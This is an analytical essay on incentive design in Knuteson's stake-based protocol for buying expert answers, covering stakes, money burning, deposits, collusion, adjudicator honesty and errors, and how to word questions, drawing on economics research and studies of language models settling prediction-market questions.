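Customers offered between $2 and $200 for an answer, and only "Researchers" chosen by Google could claim the money. A Researcher kept 75 per cent of the price and Google took the rest. Dissatisfied customers could ask for a refund, and anyone could see a Researcher's average rating and number of refunds. Researchers therefore risked their time and reputation, but they didn't put up a stake.

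In *Knowledge Market Design*, Chen, Ho and Kim (2008) posted 100 real questions that members of the public had sent to the Internet Public Library. They used only questions that took their assistants between ten and thirty minutes to answer. They offered $20 for some questions, $30 for others, and $20 plus a promised $10 tip for the rest. Half of the tips depended on a satisfactory answer. They posted each question under a new user name, so the customer had no reputation. Researchers answered 76 of the questions, and Chen and colleagues analysed 75 of the answers. They added 125 questions and answers from the Google Answers archive. Eight people with training in library reference work rated each answer without knowing its price or who had written it.

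Chen and colleagues concluded that a higher price led to longer answers but not to better ones. Across all 200 answers, answers were about 13 words longer for each extra dollar. Price had no significant effect on quality in the experiment, in the archive or in the two combined. Promised tips did not significantly affect quality either, even when the Researcher had to satisfy the customer to receive one.

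The evidence that price affects length is fairly weak. Price had no significant effect in the 75 experimental answers. The effect appears only when the archive answers are included, and the customers who bought those had set their own prices, presumably offering more for questions that needed longer answers. The lack of an effect on quality is also inconclusive, because the experiment produced only 17 to 23 answers on each set of terms and compared prices just $10 apart. Many of the questions, such as a request for information about women's rights in Indonesia, had no single right answer for X to rule on.

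Researchers with higher ratings from earlier customers wrote significantly better answers in the experiment and in the combined sample, though not in the archive answers alone. Chen and colleagues did not assign Researchers to questions at random, so they can't tell whether people worked harder to protect a good rating or had earned it by being better at the job. A customer would benefit either way, but in Knuteson's protocol Q never learns who A is, so she can't choose an answerer by past record.

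By contrast, *Predictors of answer quality in online Q&A sites*, also from 2008, by Harper, Raban, Rafaeli and Konstan, compared several free and paid sites and found that paying more led to better answers. According to *Study finds you get what you pay for* (2008), a University of Minnesota announcement, the researchers asked 126 questions, and the best answers came from Google Answers at $10 or more. At $3, Google Answers did no better than Yahoo! Answers, where anybody could reply for free.

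Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the disagreement. Their own raters had training in information work, while Harper's were undergraduates studying English, who may have mistaken length for quality. Harper's raters also judged each official answer together with the comments that other users had added for free. Both findings may also be correct. Google advised customers that $2 to $5 would buy a single link or fact and that $10 to $15 would buy half an hour's work. Raising the price from $3 to $10 might well improve an answer even if raising it from $20 to $30 does not.

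In *Why Pay?*, Hsieh, Kraut and Hudson (2010) studied 800 questions from Mahalo Answers, where anyone could answer. Half of the questions carried a reward from the person asking. Higher rewards came with more and longer answers, but customers did not give higher ratings to the answers they chose as best. An earlier field experiment by Hsieh and others found that payment raised the average quality of answers. A customer who receives several answers may care more about the best one than about the average, but Q would care about both because Q would have to test each molecule in the laboratory.

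None of these studies included a stake, so they can't show whether one would have improved the answers. They do suggest that once the reward covers the work involved, raising it further is unlikely to improve the answers much by itself.

### Upfront fees

Many online markets charge sellers for entry. *Is There an eBay for Ideas?* (Dushnitsky and Kleuter, 2011) surveyed 30 websites operating in 2008. Fourteen dealt in patents, and 16 connected entrepreneurs who had business plans with investors. Twenty sites charged sellers an upfront fee. Seven had no upfront fee but required a detailed description, which the researchers discovered by submitting vague listings and seeing which sites refused them. Three did neither. Only five sites charged buyers, although buyers usually had more money.

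Dushnitsky and Kleuter argue that the fees keep out people with worthless ideas, who would not expect to earn the money back. The websites' need for income doesn't explain why they charged the poorer side of the market. Seven of the eight newest sites screened sellers one way or the other, even though a new site badly needs listings.

An upfront fee can produce the same threshold as a stake. If A pays $50 to enter and receives $100 for a right answer, she gains or loses $50, just as she does in Knuteson's example. The two differ if Q never reports, because A would get a stake back but not a fee. With an 80 per cent chance of a report, the fee raises her threshold from 50 to 62.5 per cent.

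On the websites in the survey, however, sellers made money by finding a buyer, whether or not their ideas turned out well. A fee of this kind deters people who doubt they can make a sale, but not a fraud who is confident of making one. Dushnitsky and Kleuter did not measure the quality of the listings, so their survey shows that screening was common among sites that survived until 2008, but not that it worked.

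## Why the questioner pays the same for right and wrong answers

A stake discourages false answers only if A expects to lose it when she is wrong and keep it when she is right. That depends largely on Q's report to X. Refunding Q's $100 whenever she reports that the molecule failed would give her a reason to lie, because she would get her money back and still have the answer. She therefore pays even when the molecule does fail, though she has then paid for nothing and a refund would seem fair.

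Suppose X refunded the $100 whenever Q reported that the answer was wrong. If the molecule worked, Q could save $100 by claiming that it had failed, since she would recover her deposit and keep the molecule either way. If A expects Q to do this and X to believe her, A expects to lose her own $50 stake even if her answer is right, so she is better off not answering. Knuteson therefore makes Q pay the same amount for a wrong answer as for a right one. He points out that she already pays doctors, lawyers, accountants and mechanics on those terms.

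A smaller refund would have the same problem. If Q got back $10 for a wrong answer, she would still gain $10 by rejecting a right one. Charging her extra for wrong answers would give her a reason to report them as right.

### Why some money has to leave the deal

If the questioner always pays the same amount, the money that the answerer loses can't go to the questioner. It can't go to the adjudicator either, who would then profit from ruling against the answerer. A short proof shows that some of it has to go to an outsider.

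Suppose that X believes whatever Q reports. Let t(right) be the total Q pays after reporting that the answer was right, and t(wrong) the total she pays after reporting that it was wrong. Q tells the truth only if the true report costs her no more than the false one. For this to hold both when the answer is right and when it is wrong, t(right) must equal t(wrong). The value of the answer doesn't affect her choice, because she has the answer whichever report she sends.

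Now let t be this single payment, f X's fixed fee and a A's net gain or loss. Under budget balance, everything Q pays goes to A or X, so

a = t − f.

Neither t nor f depends on the report, so a can't depend on it either. A earns the same for a wrong answer as for a right one, and her stake has no effect. The only way out is to let some amount b go to an outsider:

a = t − f − b.

For A to gain w when she is right and lose s when she is wrong, b must be w + s larger after a wrong answer than after a right one. In Knuteson's example, the reward and the stake are $50 each, so the difference is $100, which the charity receives. Half of this is A's stake, and the other half is the part of Q's payment that A would have received as her reward. Economists call this money burning, even when a charity gets the money, because no one in the deal keeps it.

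The average loss is smaller than $100, since most answers should be right. It equals (1 − p) × (w + s), or $20 if A is 80 per cent sure and judges her own chances correctly. For someone exactly at the confidence threshold, it equals the reward. A high stake need not waste more money on average than a low one. If Q raises the stake to $450, a wrong answer burns $500, but someone who is 90 per cent sure burns only $50 on average.

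In the lecture notes *Principal-Agent Problem with Subjective Evaluations*, Georgiadis proves the same result for an employer and a worker, then asks whether the employer could sell the burned money in advance. In the protocol, an outsider who thought A was 80 per cent likely to be right would pay up to $20 for the right to collect the $100 if A was wrong. Q could put the $20 towards the price of the answer. But the outsider would then gain $100 from a verdict against A and might bribe Q to report one. Q could also buy the claim through a friend, which would bring back the refund.

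### Employers who judge performance in private

The argument comes from research on pay. *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation* (MacLeod, 2003) studies an employer who forms a private opinion of a worker's performance and can't prove it to a court. The employer would like to promise a bonus for good work, but could then avoid paying it by calling the work bad. *Stochastic contracts and subjective evaluations* (Lang, 2023) quotes MacLeod's conclusion that it is "impossible to elicit subjective information" with a budget-balanced contract.

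In the best contract of this kind, the employer pays out the full wage whatever the evaluation. The worker receives all of it unless she gets the worst possible evaluation, in which case part of it is burned, meaning that it goes to neither her nor the employer. Georgiadis explains that the employer wants to burn as little as possible, and that the worst evaluation is the most likely to mean that the worker slacked off. A dollar burned after that evaluation therefore deters more slacking than a dollar burned after a mediocre one.

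If Q could grade answers instead of marking them right or wrong, she might follow the same pattern. A would earn the full reward even if the molecule gave a disappointing yield, and would lose the stake only if it failed completely. The comparison is loose, though, because MacLeod's worker decides how hard to work, while A may already have her result and be deciding whether to sell it.

Lang explains why, under budget balance, it doesn't work to let A dispute Q's report and to fine Q whenever A does. If the fine goes to A, she will dispute every unfavourable report, including the honest ones. Once A has answered, whatever one side gains the other loses, so neither side's report is believable. If the fine goes to an outsider, A no longer profits from a false complaint, but money again leaves the deal. Lang notes that MacLeod and Tan (2016) extended the model to deliberate wrongdoing and to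 other orders in which the two sides learn and report what they know.

### Substitutes for burning money

Contracts that send money to outsiders are rare. Bester and Münster (2013), in *Subjective Evaluation versus Public Information*, mention baseball teams that fine their players and give the fines to charity, but say that such examples are hard to find. Firing people is much more common, which they explain by comparing what the employer loses in each case. Burning a dollar costs her a dollar whether the worker did well or badly, but she loses more output by firing a worker who did well than by firing one who did badly. An employer who has to fire anyone she rates poorly therefore has a reason to rate good workers honestly, and loses little by firing bad ones.

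A buyer can do something similar by refusing delivery. If a customer must return any chair he calls defective, he won't complain about a chair he wants to keep. Bester and Münster find that money burning is useful only in addition to firing, and only when the employer loses little by ending the deal. Q is an extreme case, since she loses nothing by rejecting an answer she has already read.

A could sometimes change this by sending Q an unlabelled sample of the molecule and revealing its structure only if Q reported success and paid. If Q falsely reported failure, she would never learn the structure, so a refund would give her no reason to lie as long as she valued the structure at more than its price. This would work only if A could make the sample and Q couldn't work out the structure herself, which a chemist with a good laboratory often could.

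Lang proposes random pay as another substitute, which lets all the money stay between the employer and the worker. It works if the worker dislikes risk more than the employer does. After a bad evaluation, the employer replaces the worker's fixed wage with a gamble that costs the same on average. The employer therefore saves nothing by giving a bad evaluation, but the worker would much rather have the fixed wage.

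The gamble would have to be large for A. Suppose she has $500 in savings and her utility is the logarithm of her savings. Q pays her $50 for a right answer and wants a wrong one to be as unpleasant for her as losing $50. After a wrong answer, X could toss a coin and either give A $366 of Q's money or take $266 from A and give it to Q. Q would then pay A $50 on average for a wrong answer, the same as for a right one. If A had $10,000 in savings, she would have to win $1,464 or lose $1,364 on the coin toss for it to be as unpleasant as losing $50.

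X doesn't know how A feels about risk, and a mistake would be expensive. Someone who didn't mind risk would value the coin toss at its average of $50, so she would expect to make $50 from any answer, true or false. People who enjoy gambling would have the strongest reason to guess. Q also has to be comfortable with the gamble, because if she disliked it more than A did, she would report wrong answers as right to avoid it. Lang's assumption about risk is reasonable for a large company and its employees, but less so for two anonymous scientists.

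A third possibility is to change the quantity the buyer takes. *On The (Relative) Merits of Money Burning For Optimal Contracting* (Gonzalez-Morin and Martimort, 2026) considers a buyer who orders goods from a seller who knows his own costs and would like to exaggerate them. The buyer later learns something about those costs that she can't prove in court. Suppose a factory says that each part costs $8 to make, and one of its employees tells the buyer that the true figure is closer to $5. If the price fell whenever the buyer claimed to have heard this, she would claim it every time.

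While the order size can still change, the contract can cut the quantity along with the payment, so the buyer gains nothing by inventing a leak. Gonzalez-Morin and Martimort find that this is usually cheaper than burning money. Burning could in principle get the buyer the ideal quantity and leave the seller no excess profit, but it would waste too much money. The best contract in this setting includes burning only when the buyer's information contradicts the seller's claim so strongly that the buyer is better off ordering nothing.

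Burning money becomes more attractive if the seller has to fix the quantity before the buyer learns anything. Only the money can then depend on the buyer's report, and she will report honestly only if she always pays the same total, counting both the seller's payment and the money burned. Gonzalez-Morin and Martimort still burn money only when the buyer's information strongly contradicts the seller's claim. As long as the contract limits how much it can burn, burning lowers the seller's pay without changing the quantity.

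A delivered answer resembles the case with a fixed quantity because Q has the whole molecule before she tests it and can't take less of it afterwards. On the $50 terms, X pays A and the charity a total of $100 whichever verdict Q reports, as the condition on the total requires. This comparison is an inference, since Gonzalez-Morin and Martimort model a seller who hides his costs, not one who may be mistaken. It suggests that Knuteson had a good reason to use a device that is seldom worthwhile elsewhere.

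### How large the deposit should be

Paying the same for every answer removes Q's reason to reject good ones, but doesn't give her a reason to find out whether they are good. The deposit is meant to give her that reason. She has to get it back after either verdict, or it would bias the report. *Safe Remote Purchase*, a contract described in *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022), returns the buyer's deposit only when she confirms that the goods have arrived. That makes sense for a parcel, but if Q could recover her deposit only by confirming that the molecule worked, she would confirm it whether or not it did.

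Returning the deposit after either verdict still pays Q for convincing X, whether or not her report is true. Suppose Q asked out of curiosity and would test the molecule only to get her deposit back. Let C be the cost of testing it and writing up the result, and h the chance that her honest evidence convinces X. Faking a result costs K and convinces X with probability z. Compared with saying nothing, honest evidence is worth h × D − C to her, and fake evidence is worth z × D − K. She prefers honesty to faking when

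(h − z) × D > C − K.

Suppose honest evidence costs $60 and convinces X 90 per cent of the time, while fake evidence costs $10 and convinces X 30 per cent of the time.

| Deposit | Honest evidence | Fake evidence | Q's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | −$33 | −$1 | Say nothing |
| $50 | −$15 | +$5 | Fake a result |
| $100 | +$30 | +$20 | Test the molecule |

A deposit that is too small can therefore be worse than none. Below about $33, Q stays silent and A gets her stake back. Between about $33 and $83, Q invents a result. Q will probably invent a failure, since that is easier to fake, and A will then lose her stake whether or not she was right. If A thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that Q will invent a failure, and that Q will otherwise report honestly and convince X, A's confidence threshold rises from 50 to about 56 per cent.

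Raising the deposit helps only if X can tell good evidence from bad. If X accepted half of all fakes instead of 30 per cent, the deposit would have to exceed $125 for Q to prefer running the test. If X accepted fakes as often as honest evidence, no deposit would be large enough, because faking would always be cheaper.

Larger deposits also expose honest people to larger losses. If X rejects one honest report in ten, a $100 deposit costs Q $10 on average, but a $1,000 deposit costs her $100, as much as the answer itself. She also has to do without the money until the question is settled. Knuteson says the deposit and the price need not be equal but should be of similar size, which is sensible only if the test is cheap.

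The deposit works much better when Q is testing the molecule for her own research anyway. She then already has the data, so an honest report may take less work than a fake one.

A deposit can also keep a small refund from tempting Q to lie. Suppose Q has tested the molecule and knows that it works. Honest evidence is certain to convince X and recover her $100 deposit, and false evidence of failure costs no more to write up. If X accepts half of all false reports, lying gives Q an even chance of recovering the deposit along with the refund, so even a $100 refund would leave her no better off than telling the truth. If X accepts nine false reports in ten, any refund above about $11 makes lying more profitable. The proof that some money has to leave the deal assumed that X believes everything, so less has to leave when X is better at detecting false reports. Bester and Münster reach a related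 conclusion that employers do better when a public measure of performance is more precise, even if wages depend only on the employer's own report.

### Side deals between Q and A

When A is wrong, Q and A would both like to keep the money from going to the charity. A gets $100 from X if Q reports a success and nothing if Q reports a failure, so A would pay Q up to $100 for a favourable report. Q pays the same price and recovers the same deposit whichever she reports, so she should accept almost any offer if X would believe her. If they settle on $50, A breaks even instead of losing $50, and Q pays a net $50 for the answer instead of $100.

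Lang considers this a general weakness of paying third parties. Once the employer has reached an opinion, the employer and worker both gain by rewriting the contract and sharing the money that would have gone to the third party. If they expect to do so, the penalty no longer encourages the worker to try. Lang's random pay scheme is harder to undo, provided the coin toss happens as soon as the reports are in, because whoever wins it will refuse to renegotiate.

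Q can also demand money from A when A's answer is right. Q can threaten to report a failure, which costs Q nothing if X will believe it, and A would pay up to $100 to prevent that report. If Q charges $50 for a favourable report whether or not the molecule works, A always breaks even, and it no longer matters to A whether her answer is true.

X's scrutiny and Q's deposit make these deals riskier. If Q honestly reports a failure, X returns her $100 deposit and pays A nothing, so Q and A together receive $100. If X accepts a false report of success, they receive $200. If X rejects it, Q loses her deposit and they get back only A's $50 stake. Ignoring the cost of evidence, the deal is profitable on average only if X accepts more than one in three of these false reports. With a $200 deposit, X would have to accept more than 60 per cent of them.

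A could instead pay Q to say nothing, which requires no fake evidence. A gets her stake back if the question is never settled. Q loses her deposit by staying silent but saves the cost of reporting, so both can profit if the stake is larger than the deposit minus that cost. On the $50 terms with a $100 deposit, this happens if reporting costs Q more than $50. The deposit should therefore rise with the stake. If Q raises the stake to $450 to attract only people who are 90 per cent sure, but leaves her deposit at $100, an A who is wrong would pay up to $450 for silence and Q would accept anything over $100.

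Knuteson requires anonymity to encourage frankness, and it should also stop Q and A from making deals. But it may not work between specialists. In his story, A already knows whom to call. Q may be able to guess who A is if only a few laboratories work on that kind of molecule. X can remove a telephone number from the answer but can't stop Q and A from recognising each other's work.

### Charity, spite and Buterin's email deposit

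Q might also care about the charity. Suppose she values each dollar it receives as much as ten cents of her own. Rejecting a right answer sends it an extra $100, which is worth $10 to her, and her own payment doesn't change. If X believes everything she says, she will reject every answer. But if X catches three in ten false reports, lying costs her an average of $30 of her deposit, which outweighs the $10.

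The parties can reduce this problem by choosing the recipient carefully. Knuteson asks them to agree on it in advance. A should object if Q proposes a foundation that pays for research in Q's own field. A charity that Q detests would be no better, because she would report wrong answers as right to keep money away from it. Ideally, Q wouldn't care what happened to the money.

Buterin (2015), a founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed a similar penalty for unwanted email in *Applications of Security Deposits and Prediction Markets*. Senders would attach a deposit to each message. The recipient would get a key that let her destroy the deposit or send it to a standard charity, but she couldn't keep it. If she did nothing for some number of days, the sender would get it back. Buterin thought deposits might reach a dollar and that larger ones could get more attention. Ten cents would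 put a message in the recipient's mailbox, a dollar would also set off a few notifications, and $500 would make her phone ring at full volume whatever its settings.

Because the recipient can't keep the deposit, she has no financial reason to report a message she was glad to get. Buterin says her only motive for destroying a deposit would be "pure spite". Friends would therefore rarely lose money, while spammers often would. If a spammer sent a million messages with one-dollar deposits and one recipient in a hundred reported them, the spammer would lose $10,000.

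The email scheme has no adjudicator because the recipient is the best judge of whether she wanted a message. But she could threaten to destroy the sender's dollar unless he gave her fifty cents, and carrying out the threat would cost her nothing. She would also have a reason to report every message if the money went to a charity she liked. The sums are probably too small for many people to bother.

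The email recipient doesn't leave a deposit either. Reading an email takes a few seconds, and annoyance is enough to make some people report spam. Few people would spend three months testing a molecule out of annoyance, so the questioner needs to be paid for reporting, and the adjudicator then has to check that she earned the payment.

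## The adjudicator's pay, evidence and errors

In Knuteson's protocol, X receives a fixed fee so that X earns the same whatever the verdict. If X could keep forfeited deposits, for instance, X would earn more by finding Q's evidence too weak.

But a fixed fee also gives X no reason to read the evidence. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), an expert forecaster carefully settled 100 questions about public events, taking an average of 13 minutes on each even with help from AI. A set of laboratory records would probably take longer. If the time needed for a proper reading is worth $30 to X, X earns $20 by reading and $50 by tossing a coin.

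*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) describes a German laboratory that carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for mad cow disease, after which the government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle. The laboratory seems mainly to have been cutting costs.

X also wants more customers. Suppose Q is a drug company that asks two hundred questions a year, while each answerer sells only one answer. X then has a reason to please Q, even though the fee for each question is fixed. Q mostly wants the deposit back, so X may accept weak evidence from Q, whichever answer it supports.

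*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studies a similar problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Some audits cost less than taking the readings would have. Under this system, 29 per cent of audit reports falsely put pollution below the legal limit.

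The researchers randomly chose half of 473 plants for a new system. They randomly assigned an auditor to each one and paid the auditors from a central pool. The fee was flat and high enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Each reading had a one-in-five chance of being checked by someone else without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better auditors.

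Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they can't say how much the flat fee achieved by itself. But the result is a good argument for drawing the adjudicator at random from a pool, so that a frequent customer can't choose a friendly one.

### Paying jurors to agree

In *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*, Caragiannis and Schwartzbach looked for a way to pay jurors for effort when nobody can check the verdict afterwards. In their model, several jurors study a case separately, each votes for one of two outcomes, and the majority decides. The jurors don't care who wins and want the highest payment for the least effort.

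A juror who makes no effort has an even chance of forming the right opinion. More effort makes "well-informed" jurors more likely to be right and "misinformed" ones less likely, and no juror knows which kind she is. In the main example, a well-informed juror who makes effort x is right with probability 1 − e^(−x)/2, which is about 82 per cent for one unit of effort.

Each juror's payment depends on how many others voted the same way. Let G be the extra payment a juror expects from voting for the truth instead of against it, measured in the same units as effort. If G is 2 or less, she does best to make no effort. If G is more than 2, a well-informed juror works until she is right with probability 1 − 1/G, so she is 75 per cent accurate when G is 4 and 90 per cent accurate when G is 10.

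These payments reward agreement, which causes two problems. If everyone else is tossing a coin, a juror can't improve her chance of agreeing with them by studying the case, so making no effort is always an equilibrium. And for every equilibrium in which the verdict is probably right, there is another in which every juror votes the opposite way and the verdict is probably wrong.

Caragiannis and Schwartzbach argue that jurors will still tend towards the truth if most are well-informed and they start out making some effort and voting honestly. They simulated 100 jurors who saw how the others had voted and adjusted their own behaviour over 50 rounds. When they paid each juror in the majority less than about 2.5 units, the verdicts were mostly random. Above that, the jury was usually right if enough jurors were well-informed and usually wrong otherwise, so higher pay helps only when the jury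 is already likely to understand the case.

They also calculated the lowest payments that would support an equilibrium in which a chosen share of votes was for the truth. Payments designed for a 75 per cent share often produced random verdicts when the two kinds of juror were about equally common. Those payments hardly rewarded being on the winning side of a close vote, so jurors made less effort, which made close votes more likely.

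A panel of jurors could read Q's evidence in place of X, but X's $50 fee would be too small to split among them. If there are five jurors, only the majority share the fee, and a unit of effort costs each juror $10, then the most a juror can earn is about $17, in a three-to-two vote. To make her start reading, the difference between majority and minority pay would have to be at least $20. Fining the minority would widen that difference, but the jurors would then need to put up stakes of their own.

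### Reputation and the largest bribe

Knuteson relies on X's wish for future business. Let d be the chance that people find out about a crooked verdict, V the value of the business X would then lose, and B the largest bribe anyone would offer. X stays honest if

d × V > B.

On the $50 terms, an answerer who is wrong would pay X up to $100 for a favourable verdict, just as she would pay Q for a favourable report. Q might never notice, because she gets her deposit back either way and the rules don't oblige X to tell her what A received. If the chance of exposure is 10 per cent, X's future business must be worth more than $1,000 for X to refuse a $100 bribe. That is the profit from 50 questions if X makes $20 on each after costs. Showing Q the verdict and the charity's receipt might raise the chance of exposure to 50 per cent, and the profit from ten questions would then be enough.

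The largest bribe A would pay equals the reward plus the stake, so it grows quickly as Q asks for more confidence. With a $50 reward, a favourable verdict is worth $500 to A at a 90 per cent threshold and $5,000 at 99 per cent. In a sale a thousand times larger than Knuteson's example, A would pay up to $100,000. If X's profits grow in the same proportion, the same number of future sales will keep X honest, provided those sales are equally large. An adjudicator who normally handles $100 questions has too little future profit at risk to be trusted with a single $100,000 question, and one who is about to retire has none.

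X can also threaten to give a false verdict unless a correct answerer pays, just as Q can threaten to make a false report.

Strausz's model of certifiers leads to a similar inequality. In each period, a certifier meets a new seller, whose product is worth somewhere between 0 and 1. Buyers discover the true quality after use and never again trust a certifier who has lied. The certifier charges a fee p, and an honest inspection costs c. A dollar in the next period is worth δ today, and a bribe of one dollar is worth λ to the certifier. Honesty is sustainable if

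δ/(1 − δ) × (1 − 2p)(p − c) ≥ λ(1 − p).

The left side is the present value of future profits, and the right side is what the largest possible bribe is worth to the certifier. Future profits must be worth at least six times the average profit from one period if inspections cost nothing, bribes keep their full value, and the certifier charges the most profitable fee, 0.25.

Strausz concludes that honest certification needs high fees and plenty of future work, and that one large certifier can stay honest at a lower fee than several who share the market. Competition could therefore make adjudicators cheaper but less trustworthy. In his model buyers always discover a lie, but the parties to an anonymous private sale often wouldn't, so the adjudicator would need even more future business to stay honest.

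Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions enforced contracts at the medieval Champagne fairs, a popular example of trade between strangers. Some economists have modelled the judges there as private adjudicators with reputations to protect, but this finding makes the fairs poor evidence that reputation can enforce contracts without a court.

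### Mistaken verdicts

An honest and careful X will still make mistakes. Let α be the probability that X passes a wrong answer and β the probability that X fails a right one. If A has probability p of being right, X rules in her favour with probability p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α. Answering pays if this is greater than t, the confidence threshold under a perfect adjudicator. As long as α and β add up to less than 1, A should answer when

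p > (t − α)/(1 − α − β).

| Wrong answers that pass (α) | Right answers that fail (β) | Actual threshold if t = 50% | Actual threshold if t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 0% | 44% | 89% |
| 0% | 10% | 56% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 100% |

When both error rates are 10 per cent, the errors cancel out at a threshold of 50 per cent. At a threshold of 90 per cent, they keep out everyone who isn't certain. Even a certain answerer only breaks even, because she loses her $450 stake one time in ten and gains $50 the other nine times. If Q wants people who are at least 90 per cent sure, and knows how often X errs, she should ask for a stake of about $228 instead.

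The adjudicator's mistakes also make lying cheaper. An answerer who knows the truth normally gives up $100 by lying on the $50 terms, but with both error rates at 10 per cent she gives up only $80 on average.

Research on crime uses the same arithmetic. In *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) explain that punishing the innocent makes honesty less rewarding, so it weakens deterrence as much as acquitting the guilty if people are indifferent to risk, and more if they dislike it. In two laboratory experiments where participants could steal from one another, both errors weakened deterrence, and wrongful punishment weakened it more. Unlike a potential thief, who can be wrongly punished even when honest, A can avoid wrongful punishment by not answering, so when X fails right answers, Q also loses some of the people who know most.

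Tests of language models as adjudicators give some idea of how common errors might be. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correctly settled 89.3 per cent of 1,660 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. People who proposed answers to UMA, the system that settles Polymarket's questions, were right 98.2 per cent of the time. If right and wrong answers are equally likely to be misjudged, an adjudicator with the human error rate would raise a 90 per cent threshold for answering to about 91.5 per cent. With GPT-4o's error rate, nobody would be willing to answer.

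Disputed cases are harder to score. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) asked five models to settle 259 disputed Polymarket questions. The best model agreed with the final ruling in 89.58 per cent of cases. But holders of UMA's tokens decided those rulings by vote, and they can be wrong too, so the figure measures agreement more than accuracy.

### Inconclusive evidence

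Sometimes X can't tell whether an answer is right, and someone has to bear the cost. If A received her reward anyway, she would do best to give answers that nobody could test. If A lost her stake, Q could cause that loss just by failing to report. If Q got her deposit back, she would have no reason to run the test.

Knuteson puts the cost mainly on Q, who chose the question and does the testing. This is reasonable if she was lazy but harsh if she ran an honest experiment and got an unclear result. X could return half the deposit for a documented attempt, but Q could then earn $50 by running a careless test.

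Knuteson's standard of proof, beyond reasonable doubt, makes such cases more common. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) illustrates how a strict standard can reduce the number of questions decided. Three language models received the same search results for 1,189 questions that the prediction market Kalshi had already settled. Their combined votes were right 83.43 per cent of the time. When all three agreed with high confidence, they were right 97.87 per cent of the time, but this happened on only 47 per cent of questions. The implied accuracy on the rest is about 71 per cent.

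Suppose X had the same error rates and was equally likely to misjudge right and wrong answers. X could rule on every case, or rule only on the clear ones and leave the others unsettled under Knuteson's rules.

| | Rule on every case | Rule only on clear cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases settled | 100% | 47% |
| Errors among settled cases | 16.6% | 2.1% |
| Average gain if A is certain, $50 stake | +$33 | +$22 |
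| Average gain if A is certain, $450 stake | −$33 | +$18 |
| What A gives up by lying, $50 stake | $67 | $45 |
| Average deposit lost by an honest Q | $0 | $53 |

With a $50 stake, both Q and A would prefer X to rule on every case, and A would have more reason to tell the truth. With a $450 stake, only the strict standard makes answering worthwhile. But under that standard Q has less than an even chance of recovering her deposit, so she will report only if assembling the evidence costs her less than $47. A strict standard can still be worthwhile at low stakes if Q would otherwise invent evidence, a possibility not included in the table.

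Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2011) describes the same kind of trade-off in law. Weaker standards of proof can deter more bad conduct, but they also discourage good conduct by people who fear a mistaken verdict. He finds that the best standard depends on almost entirely different factors from those behind traditional legal rules. According to his *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, if deterrence were all that mattered, the best standard would maximise the gap between the chances of a correct and an incorrect penalty. On the figures above, X would then rule on every case.

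Kota's results also suggest that a panel should vote without discussing the case first. When the models debated, their accuracy fell to about 76 per cent, because some that had been right switched to the answers of models that were confidently wrong. Without debate, combining the votes was only one percentage point more accurate than using the best single model, because the three models tended to make the same mistakes. Stronger models might do better.

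### Wording the question

X may understand the evidence and still not know what the question means. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, an essay from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. It did, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came, so the question settled as "no". The essay also describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat for less than $100. By late 2021 it was unclear what counted as "regularly" or as a "restaurant", and the dispute went to an arbiter.

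Naming a source in advance works only if the source publishes what X needs. Bosse and colleagues built an AI system that wrote 1,499 forecasting questions. In the sample of 100 that their expert checked, three could not be settled. The named sources for two didn't publish the required data, and a US government shutdown had stopped data collection for the third. The researchers estimate that about 4 per cent of their questions would need to be cancelled, compared with about 8 per cent on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions.

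Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell question writers to make the title match the conditions for settling the question. The *Question Approval Checklist* asks whether the headline makes a stronger or weaker claim than those conditions. A precise question can still fail to capture what the asker wants to know. Metaculus calls "When will the United States collapse?" a poor question and suggests asking for the country's score in the Freedom in the World report for 2050. X could settle the second question easily, but someone worried about collapse might not learn much from the answer.

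Knuteson's example, "What molecule will enable the following reaction?", is ambiguous without its accompanying paragraphs. Suppose A is 80 per cent sure that her molecule will produce at least a trace of the product, but only 40 per cent sure that it will give the 50 per cent yield Q needs. If X is equally likely to read "enable" either way, A has a 60 per cent chance of a favourable verdict. She will answer on the $50 terms, although her molecule probably isn't good enough for Q.

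If Q asks on 1 March and the test takes three months, a better version would be:

> Name one molecule, by its full structure, that gives reaction R a yield of at least 50 per cent within 24 hours at 25 °C. It must not be on the attached list of molecules that Q has already tried. Using the attached method, Q will run the reaction three times with the named molecule and once with a known molecule that should yield about 20 per cent. Laboratory L will measure the yields, or laboratory M if L is unavailable. If the known molecule performs as expected, the answer is right if at least two of the three yields reach 50 per cent, and wrong otherwise. Q must send X the measurements by 1 September. If nobody can make the starting material, X will cancel the question.

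A now has a 40 per cent chance of being right and stays out. The list prevents her from selling Q something Q already knows. The run with the known molecule makes it harder for Q to pass off a botched experiment as a failure. The second laboratory keeps the question from depending on a single source, and the date leaves three months for delays.

The last sentence deals with a false premise. Without it, an expert who knew that nobody could make the starting material could not profit from telling Q, because only a molecule is allowed as an answer. False premises can also make a question too easy. Bosse and colleagues found that language models without web access might generate a question about whether a space mission would take place by the end of 2025 when it had already been postponed to 2026. An answerer who had read the news could then collect the reward without doing any other work.

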